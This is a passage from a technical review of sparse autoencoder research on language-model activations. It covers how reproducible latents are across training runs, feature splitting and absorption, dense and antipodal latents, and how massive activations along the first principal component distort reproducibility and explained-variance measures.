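A set of directions spread evenly over r dimensions has an effective rank of r. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, stable latents had an effective rank of about 620 (0.80 of the total dimensions). Equally large sets of unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 (0.59 to 0.65 of the total), depending on how strictly the researchers defined "unstable".

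The group then found that unstable latents from different runs lie in largely the same subspace, even though their individual directions rarely recur. They took the subspace spanned by the main axes of one run's unstable latents and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable latents lay in it. The share was almost as large as for latents from the same run. A classifier trained to pick out unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run also worked nearly as well on another.

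Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They built the data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. On average, 1.6 of the features in the plane were active at once, and many sets of directions within the plane therefore work about equally well.

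However, the 20 features were real, and the data still contained information about them. The researchers selected vectors on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the other latents' contributions and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the planted directions than the SAE's latents were. This method can't yet find features in a language model, because it relied on knowing how many features lay in the plane, and replacing the latents with the cluster centres did not improve reconstruction.

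Two facts limit what the subspace result shows. A subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions would contain about 60 per cent of the squared length of even a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. Also, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, the artificial example shows that a low-dimensional region can cause instability, but not that it causes every case in a real model. A dominant PC1 or features that lie on curves could also leave an SAE with several equally good choices.

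The latents in this reproducible subspace are active on fewer than 2 tokens in 1,000 on average, so the subspace is not necessarily dense, and the ambiguity affects rare latents as well as directions that vary on every token. For this part of the activations, the evidence for a shared subspace is better than the evidence for any particular set of directions.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents from different models. They paired latents that were active on the same tokens and measured how similarly the decoder directions were arranged relative to one another, ignoring rotations of the whole space. The arrangements were more similar than for random pairings, especially in middle layers. But the researchers kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens,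 so the result describes the latents that correspond best rather than whole dictionaries.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

When the dictionary size changes, a latent may disappear even if the SAE still represents the same information. Researchers distinguish three ways this happens.

**Splitting** replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text that became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting may reflect finer features in the model, but it also occurs when there are none. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues generated data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best two-latent dictionary over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

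**Absorption** makes a general latent miss cases that a more specific one covers. In Shi and colleagues' example from Gemma-2-2B, the latent for words starting with S misses "short", which has its own latent. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect.

The sparsity objective rewards combining two features into one latent. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular features, each with strength 1. On the word "short", the correct dictionary needs two active latents with a total activation of 2. A single latent halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. This lowers the L1 penalty and, in a TopK SAE, leaves room for another active latent.

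**Hedging** merges correlated features when the dictionary has too few latents. Suppose "court" and "judge" are separate features that often occur together, and an SAE has only one latent for both. A direction between the two gives a lower average error than either feature's own direction. The same is true when L0 is too low, but hedging happens even if enough latents can be active.

Small SAE dictionaries tend to merge features, while large ones tend to split them or leave gaps. There may be no size that avoids all three problems.

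### Stitching dictionaries and taking latents apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries of different sizes converge on the same list of features. They call features canonical if the list is unique and complete and each feature is atomic, meaning that it cannot be divided into simpler parts. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small had between 768 and 98,304 latents.

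To test completeness, Leask and colleagues stitched latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They called a latent "novel" if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In one dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with a dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding novel latents usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information and not just described it more coarsely. Adding latents above the threshold usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information. The researchers had to swap these in for their counterparts instead.

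Some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two latents active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". This larger dictionary is sparser because it needs only one active latent at a time, but its latents are combinations of simpler features.

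The group looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

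The stitching test is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the meta-SAE is weaker evidence that large ones aren't atomic. It explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis didn't cover activations or interventions. The decomposition would look much the same even if the model had a single feature for Einstein whose direction was close to those for science and Germany because the concepts are related.

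Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the strongest argument that a fixed list of features is compatible with the learned features changing as the SAE grows. They prove that if such a list exists, and the SAE allows a suitable number of active latents, then larger dictionaries recover more of the list, starting with the most common features. Features recovered by a small SAE should therefore persist in every larger one.

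They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes of SAE, which went up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents. For principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15 per cent, so the sparse directions depended much less on the choice of text.

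The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its narrower versions. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a general feature and a special case of it does not rule this out, because it assumes an L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents. If that limit is high enough for every feature in the text to be active, merging a general feature with a specific one has no benefit.

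These results weaken the case that larger dictionaries simply divide the same information more finely. They don't show that the remaining 30 per cent of small-dictionary latents correspond to true features, and a vector for a whole text may be structured differently from a residual-stream vector for one token.

### Making dictionaries agree

To make SAEs more reproducible, Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely and use it when choosing training settings. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka SAE by giving every latent a fixed place in the dictionary. The resulting SAEs were more consistent than Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Matching already ignores the order of latents, so any real gain must come from changes in which directions the SAE learns.

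Some apparent improvements in agreement between runs come from starting them identically. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed building each dictionary direction from averages of real data points, and reported much higher agreement than the roughly 0.5 for TopK SAEs on a vision model. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs began with identical decoder directions, so they agreed perfectly before training, and their final agreement is not good evidence that they learned the same features. With different random starts on Pythia-160M, the archetypal SAEs ended up about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK SAEs.

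Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on sparse probing and automated interpretability and slightly lower on two tests of targeted edits. Stability therefore doesn't require worse reconstruction, although this method needs several SAEs to produce one. The further training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

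Even if retrained dictionaries agreed more closely, we still wouldn't know which level of detail is right. A true feature basis could contain both "dog" and "golden retriever". A small dictionary with only the first and a large one with only the second would then each be correct but incomplete. Alternatively, the model might represent a golden retriever as a combination of "dog" and several other features, and the "golden retriever" latent would be shorthand for that combination. Retraining can't distinguish these cases, because a common combination may produce the same latent in every run.

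## Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

SAEs tend to contain a few dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens even though SAE training rewards sparsity. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, and fewer than about 80 of the latents (0.06 per cent) were dense. But dense latents make up a much larger share of the latents active on an average token than of the dictionary. If 70 latents are each active on 20 per cent of tokens, an average token has 14 of them active, out of a total (L0) of fewer than 100 in these SAEs.

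A list of only sparse features could be complete if dense latents are by-products of SAE training, but not if they reflect signals that the model itself keeps active on most tokens.

### Why sparse training allows dense latents

Limiting L0 restricts the average number of latents active per token, but not how often any one latent is active. A latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, the same as 500 latents that are each active on 1 token in 1,000. Training will therefore keep a dense latent if it reduces reconstruction error by more than the sparse latents it displaces would. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained this in 2025 for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, and noted that much the same is true of TopK SAEs.

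An L1 penalty also increases with the strength of each activation, so it discourages strong dense latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compared several SAE designs by counting the latents active on more than 1 per cent of tokens. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13 such latents, while a TopK SAE had 54 at an L0 of only 20 and 261 at an L0 of 50.

A very high L0 encourages dense latents for a different reason. When an SAE can use nearly as many latents as there are dimensions, it can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance, as PCA does. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), SAEs for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, began to move towards such solutions at about 256 active latents and had many dense latents at 512. A very high L0 can't explain the dense latents in SAEs with an L0 below 100.

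### Reasons to suspect an artefact

Researchers initially distrusted dense latents because they could not interpret them. In a TopK SAE with 100 active latents per token, Anthropic found dozens of dense latents that seemed largely uninterpretable. Dense latents looked much better in SAEs with fewer active latents, so Anthropic considered them pathological only at high L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found dense latents less interpretable than other latents, though the gap was smaller in sparser SAEs.

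Gao and colleagues' evidence points both ways. They examined the densest latents in many SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained with different settings, and kept finding the same ones:

- a latent that becomes more active later in the text (active on about 40 per cent of tokens);
- a latent that is more active earlier in the text, apart from the first token (35 per cent);
- a latent for the first token (30 per cent);
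- a latent for repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves (20 per cent).

Random training errors would be unlikely to produce the same four latents every time. However, the latents for the first token and for repetition had many weaker activations on apparently unrelated text, and each had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these partners resulted from failed optimisation and only cancelled the weaker activations.

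### A penalty on frequent latents

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. If fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the new penalty has the form

λ × the sum over all latents of (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀).

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second is negligible for rare latents and becomes larger than the first once a latent's frequency exceeds f₀. If f₀ is 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens adds 3.0 to the penalty, while 500 latents that are each active on 1 token in 1,000 add about 0.5 in total.

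The penalty removed most dense latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and left the frequencies of the others almost unchanged. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. Average interpretability scores showed no clear improvement, but Smith and colleagues argue that a simple average is the wrong measure. A dictionary could reconstruct the activations almost entirely with a few meaningless dense latents and still get an excellent average score if all its other latents represented specific word pairs. When the researchers weighted each latent's score by its frequency, the SAEs trained with the penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs.

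The team was unsure whether this was progress. A latent active on 40 per cent of tokens could become eight equally uninterpretable latents, each active on 5 per cent. One reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the team's post that describes the penalty, objected that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's features, even if interpretability scores rose. A member of the team replied that this was quite plausible.

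Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the penalty in its next public set of SAEs, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). With an aggressive setting, no latent was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. If an SAE trained this way has no dense latents, that isn't evidence that the model's activations are sparse.

### Removing the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested the artefact explanation directly. They worked with layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, as follows:

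1. Train a TopK SAE on the activation vectors and find its dense latents.
2. Remove from every activation vector the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents.
3. Train a new SAE on what is left.
4. As a control, repeat the last two steps with an equal number of latents that aren't dense.

In step 3, the new SAE had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have returned. Training ordinary SAEs for longer did not remove their dense latents, whose number levelled off early.

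The experiment is strong evidence that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations, but weaker evidence that each dense latent is a dense feature. A latent active on 20 per cent of tokens could be a blend of 20 sparse features that are each active on a different 1 per cent. If the directions of those features lay mostly in the removed subspace, the blend would disappear too. The control also matched the number of latents but not the variance they explained. A subspace with equal variance but no dense latents would have been a better comparison, if one exists.

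An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that SAEs trained from different seeds find the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. The evidence is stronger for the subspace than for the individual directions, as it is for the rare, unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied.

### Two latents for one line

Sun and colleagues' explanation for opposite latents is simpler than failed optimisation. In a standard SAE, activations cannot be negative, so a single latent can cover only half of a line. Suppose that a model stores a quantity x along a direction v, and that x can be positive or negative. The SAE can represent it with two latents:

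ReLU(x) · v + ReLU(−x) · (−v) = x · v.

If x is 2, the first latent contributes 2v and the second is off. If x is −2, the first is off and the second contributes 2 times −v. Together, the two latents cover both directions along one line. An SAE that allowed negative strengths, like the modified ones Nelson and colleagues trained, would need only one latent.

Sun and colleagues measure how closely latent i fits this pattern with an antipodality score:

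sᵢ = the maximum over all other latents j of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where e and d are a latent's encoder and decoder directions and cos is cosine similarity. If both pairs of directions are nearly opposite, both similarities are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such copies. Most latents that were active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also scored highly in an SAE for GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

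According to the workshop paper, the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token. That counts against Gao and colleagues' conjecture, because one latent can cancel another's stray activations only when both are active. It also means each latent's frequency understates how often the model uses the line. If each latent in a pair is active on 40 per cent of tokens, the model uses the line on 80 per cent. A quantity that varied evenly around zero on every token would appear as two latents, each active on at most half of all tokens.

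Dense latents do not always form opposite pairs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers from their inputs. Six had plausible meanings, including content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence might end. None formed opposite pairs, and even the latents for likely and unlikely sentence endings had a similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic points out that a transcoder describes transformations rather than the contents of a vector, so there is no reason to expect the same geometry as in an SAE. The group was also surprised that any dense latents remained in a dictionary of 30 million, which might have split them into sparser ones. It took this as a hint that all ten have some interpretable role, but did not test the proposed meanings.

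### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then looked for the meanings of dense latents in public SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. They identified six classes of dense latents, with an automated test for each. They chose the tests' cut-offs themselves, mainly to illustrate the classes.

| Class | Test | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The readout has a rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, text position throughout |
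| Context binding | Over 75 per cent of the changes that steering causes are in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Output entropy | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where it barely affects the scores of next tokens | Last layers |
| Initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses most start with the same character | Final layer |
| Meaningful words | A word's part of speech predicts whether the latent is active, with a score above 0.75 | Early layers |
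| First principal component | Cosine similarity with PC1 is above 0.75 | Across layers |

**Position** is a natural candidate for a dense feature, because every token has one and it always affects which token is likely to come next. To predict a full stop, for example, a model needs information about the sentence's length so far. When the researchers inserted extra line breaks into a text, a latent for paragraph position did not respond to them, so it probably tracks real paragraphs. Full stops and line breaks often occur together, though, so the tests could not always separate sentence latents from paragraph latents.

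**Context-binding** latents are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that each direction has one meaning. They stay active over long stretches of text, but their apparent topic changes from one text to another. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a passage about the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test whether these directions influence the model, Sun and colleagues collected the phrases that had activated each latent in the pair. They then had the model continue a text once without steering and once with steering towards each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's contribution and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5 per cent of the judgements that changed with steering changed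 in the intended direction.

For the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of continuations unclear when it compared them with phrases from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when the phrases came from other texts. The pairs may therefore act as registers that hold the current topic, whatever it is, rather than represent a particular one. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each direction has a constant meaning too abstract for people to recognise. If the pairs are registers, a list of directions could include them, but it would need a rule for working out what each one means in a given text.

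**Entropy** measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and is highest when many tokens are about equally likely. The unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token, and entropy latents align with the few directions that hardly affect any score. Sun and colleagues used the ten directions with the least effect. At layer 25, only 0.4 per cent of latents were substantially aligned with these directions, but 75 per cent of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40 per cent of all dense latents.

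A direction that barely affects the scores directly can still change the output probabilities, because the model rescales the vector just before computing the scores. Suppose the only two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88 per cent. If the model doubles the vector's length by adding a component in a direction that affects neither score directly, the rescaling halves both scores. The first token's probability then falls to 73 per cent, though it is still the more likely of the two.

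Removing one such pair of latents from the residual stream lowered the entropy of the output, as this explanation predicts. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. These experiments test a specific mechanism, so they are better evidence of function than exists for the other classes. But some latents in the same class had almost no effect on entropy and may do something else.

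**Initial-letter** latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a given letter. At the final layer, 114 latents did this, and 21 of them were dense, making up about a fifth of the layer's dense latents. One for R was active on 16 per cent of tokens. Latents for particular letter combinations were much rarer, and one for BR was active on only 0.6 per cent. The same kind of signal can therefore appear as a dense or a sparse latent, depending on how finely the dictionary divides it, and 10 per cent isn't a natural boundary between the two.

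The evidence for **meaningful-word** latents is weaker. No single part of speech predicted their activity well, so the researchers combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category. The combined category scored about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Because the researchers chose this category to fit the latents, it may not be the one the model uses.

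The last class is a single pair of latents that reconstructs most of **PC1**. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The full study supports this only for PC1. Most other dense latents lie largely outside even the top five components, so the dense subspace is not just the highest-variance part of the activations. The PC1 pair persisted when the SAE's size or L0 changed, and few similar latents appeared. What the pair represents remains unclear.

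### How dense latents change across layers

The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two layers. In early layers, the share peaks briefly because of latents just above the 10 per cent threshold, mostly related to parts of speech. These peaks do not appear with thresholds of 20 or 30 per cent, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in SAE training.

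The researchers also compared the dense subspaces of different layers by the angles between them, which are near 0° when two subspaces largely overlap and near 90° when they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen sparse latents per layer were nearly perpendicular across all layers, so the overlap is specific to the dense latents.

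This order fits what the latents appear to do, which is to track position and word type in early layers, track the topic in middle layers, and prepare the output in the last layers. It also means that no single dense subspace could be removed from every layer, and that a list of dense features would have to be specific to a layer or a range of layers.

### Adding dense structure to the list

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy blends of sparse features, but no test yet distinguishes such blends from dense features. They interpreted latents in only one model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer.

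Even the explained latents may not align with the directions the model uses. Sparsity does little to single out one set of axes in a dense subspace, and the latents that respond to both sentence and paragraph position may mix two features.

The evidence is against the claim that activations consist only of rarely active features. Position and output entropy are useful to represent at every token, and the entropy latents affect the model's output in the way expected from a specific mechanism. A true feature basis could still exist if it had both a dense part and a sparse part. The dense part may be small. The initial-letter figures imply about 100 dense latents at layer 25, which can span at most about 4 per cent of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, and less if most of them form opposite pairs. However, the number of dimensions doesn't measure how much of the variance or the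 computation depends on them.

Sun and colleagues argue that future methods should reserve some capacity for dense subspaces rather than penalise dense latents. McDougall and colleagues already do something similar in their transcoders by adding a linear map from input to output, so that the sparse latents need to represent only what the map can't. This improved reconstruction for a given number of active latents. An SAE could not use an unrestricted linear map, because its input and target are the same vector and the map would copy it. It would need a map limited to a few dimensions, and researchers would have to decide how many.

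Another option is to replace individual latents with learned subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, train an SAE that activates a few groups of directions at a time and adjusts how many dimensions each group uses. They designed it for features that occupy several dimensions, and it reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. A group could in principle represent a dense subspace without fixing particular axes inside it. But the SAE still limits how many groups can be active, so a group needed on every token would always take up one of the active slots.

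## Principal components and low-dimensional subspaces

PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them. A direction can rank first because activations vary along it on most tokens, as in a dense subspace, or because they take extreme values along it on very few tokens. In many language models, a few extreme tokens produce most of the variance. The first principal component (PC1) then reveals little about what the model represents, but it distorts the usual measures of an SAE's accuracy and reproducibility.

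### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in a model's activation vectors can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in only two fixed entries of the vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break of a text. Their values barely depend on the text. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they also stay largely constant through most of the middle layers.

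Massive activations affect attention. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can read from must sum to one, even when the head has no useful information to move. Much of the weight then goes to tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks. A head reads nearly the same values from a sink whatever the current token is, so these values act as a constant offset in the head's output.

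A few such tokens can dominate the variance. If 1.4 per cent of tokens lie 3,000 units out along one direction and the rest lie at zero, the variance along that direction is 0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000², or about 124,000. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 4,000, this direction accounts for 97 per cent of the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports nearly the same percentages in GPT-2. PC1 accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested.

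Leaving out the first token of each text reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 per cent, because tokens other than the first also have massive activations. PC1's dominance comes from training. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5 per cent of the variance where tokens enter the model, about 93 per cent in the middle layers and 6 per cent after the final rescaling. In untrained copies of the model, it accounts for about 4 or 5 per cent throughout.

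PC1 seems to encode little about the text. In Pythia-1.4B, the readout along PC1 is almost perfectly correlated with the length of the activation vector. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers on four tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story. The classifiers averaged 38 to 40 per cent accuracy when given only PC1, compared with about 35 per cent for guessing. They reached 79 to 86 per cent when given the full vector, and removing PC1 from it made almost no difference.

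The model still depends on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 value in Llama-3.1-8B with its overall average, the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average for each position in the text, the loss returned to 2.60. Llama therefore depends on having the massive value at the right position, but not on how PC1 differs between texts. In Qwen, using the average for each position reversed only part of the increase in loss. A complete list of features would have to include PC1, but in most of these models it would be a single entry unrelated to any topic.

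### Why retraining gives different latents for PC1

Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, with 64 latents active per token. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's prediction loss increased. They then looked for matching latents in other runs, using the usual similarity threshold of 0.7.

One would expect the most important latents to be the most reproducible. In five of the ten models, however, only about 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of the whole dictionary. (The paper's detailed results give 4 to 13 per cent for the top 50.)

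This happens because an SAE can rebuild a single direction in many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. Consider two latents with the directions

- d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u
- d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

Their sum is v, so an SAE can represent a value a along PC1 by activating both latents with strength a. Another run can do the same with a different perpendicular direction in place of u, and each of its latents has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with d₁ and d₂. Both runs reconstruct PC1 perfectly, and TopK does not favor either solution, or a single latent along v, as long as the SAE has spare latents.

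The example also explains why these latents seem so important. If a is 3,000 and we remove d₁, the reconstruction loses half of the PC1 value and gains an error of 2,600 along u, because d₁ no longer cancels d₂'s component in that direction. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top latents that lay outside PC1. This reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage, even though the SAE still rebuilt PC1 correctly. A large ablation effect for such a latent is therefore evidence of cancellation within the SAE, but it is little evidence about which features the model uses.

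The real dictionaries had 38 to 106 of these partly aligned latents, about 1 per cent of all live latents, and almost none recurred. Some dictionaries also had a latent that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these latents recurred in every run, much like the dense PC1 pair in Gemma 2 2B.

An L1 penalty favors the solution with the lower total activation. In the example, d₁ and d₂ need a total activation of 2a, while one latent along v needs only a. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, more reproducible than TopK SAEs.

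But the penalty did not produce a single latent for PC1. The number of partly aligned latents in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73 per cent of the top 50. The runs now divided PC1 among many latents in similar ways. The penalty can produce this consistency by favouring the same one of several equally good solutions each time, so the consistency is weak evidence that the shared latents match the model's own features.

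The result also depends on how researchers rank the latents. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the ranking for GPT-2, without changing the dictionaries, 70 per cent of the top 50 latents recurred. Across whole dictionaries, more important latents were slightly more reproducible. The problem is therefore confined to the very top of the ranking, where researchers usually look for latents to study.

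### How PC1 inflates explained variance

Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let U be the share of all variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. We can split U into a part along PC1 and a part outside it:

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U_rest.

U₁ is the unexplained share of the variance along PC1, and U_rest is the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. This leaves

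U_rest ≈ U / (1 − w).

The true error outside PC1 is twice the reported error if PC1 holds half of the variance, and ten times the reported error if it holds 90 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, w, is 0.9989, so the factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, leaving 0.037 per cent unexplained. Multiplying that by 890 gives 33 per cent unexplained outside PC1. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would have explained about 99.9 per cent of the total variance.

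Many public SAEs are less affected because their developers normalise activations or leave out extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was typically 2 to 5 per cent larger than the total error for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice as large. For Qwen Scope, it was about 100 times as large on all tokens. After they removed the 0.8 per cent of tokens with the longest vectors, it was about 3 per cent larger in early and middle layers. Qwen Scope's developers had also excluded such tokens from training. An explained-variance score therefore means little unless we know which tokens it includes and how the researchers scaled the activations.

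### Setting PC1 aside

The simplest remedy is to handle PC1 separately. Delisle and Tan subtracted the PC1 part from every activation vector, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the exact PC1 part back to the reconstruction. The table shows results for five of the ten models. "Recurring" is the share of latents that have a match in another run, before and after this change.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 recurring | Whole dictionary recurring |
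|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% → 73.0% | 46.6% → 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6.0% → 92.0% | 62.9% → 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 66.2% → 68.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% → 99.5% | 47.8% → 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92.0% → 94.5% | 58.1% → 60.6% |

The change also improved reconstruction outside PC1, by 34 per cent in Qwen and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1, which leaves almost none for anything else. In Qwen, it uses about 27 this way even on ordinary tokens.

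Removing PC1 changed accuracy on the four classification tasks by less than one percentage point on average when the classifiers used 20 latents, so the ordinary dictionaries already contained latents that detect these concepts about as well. Agreement across whole dictionaries also stayed between 44 and 68 per cent. PC1 therefore explains why the top-ranked latents change from run to run, but not why a third to a half of all latents do. Removing more components seems to add little. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the recurring share of the top 50 latents from 4 to 86 per cent, while removing between 2 and 50 components gave 74 to 90 per cent.

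### PCA and SAEs with the same number of coefficients

With PC1 out of the way, we can ask whether the remaining activations are better described by principal components or by a sparse dictionary. Delisle and Tan compared three methods that each use 64 numbers per token:

- Fixed PCA uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token.
- Adaptive PCA can use any components after PC1, and picks the 64 with the largest values on each token.
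- The SAE picks 64 latents on each token from a dictionary four times as large as the number of dimensions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, fixed PCA left 0.69 of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, adaptive PCA left 0.59, and the SAE left 0.25. The three methods ranked in the same order in all nine models compared. Across those models, the SAE left between 0.12 and 0.32 unexplained, and adaptive PCA left between 0.21 and 0.64.

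The poor result for fixed PCA shows that the variance outside PC1 is spread over far more than 64 dimensions, so a small dense subspace can't account for most of it. Adaptive PCA's lead over fixed PCA is not evidence of sparsity, because picking the largest values for each vector helps with any data. In Gaussian data with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, 64 fixed directions capture 1.6 per cent of the variance, while the 64 largest values of each vector capture about 12 per cent.

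The SAE's lead over adaptive PCA is more informative. Both methods select 64 directions per token. PCA's directions must be perpendicular and follow the overall variance, whereas the SAE can learn directions that individual tokens use. We would expect this large gap if activations contain sparse structure that PCA can't find.

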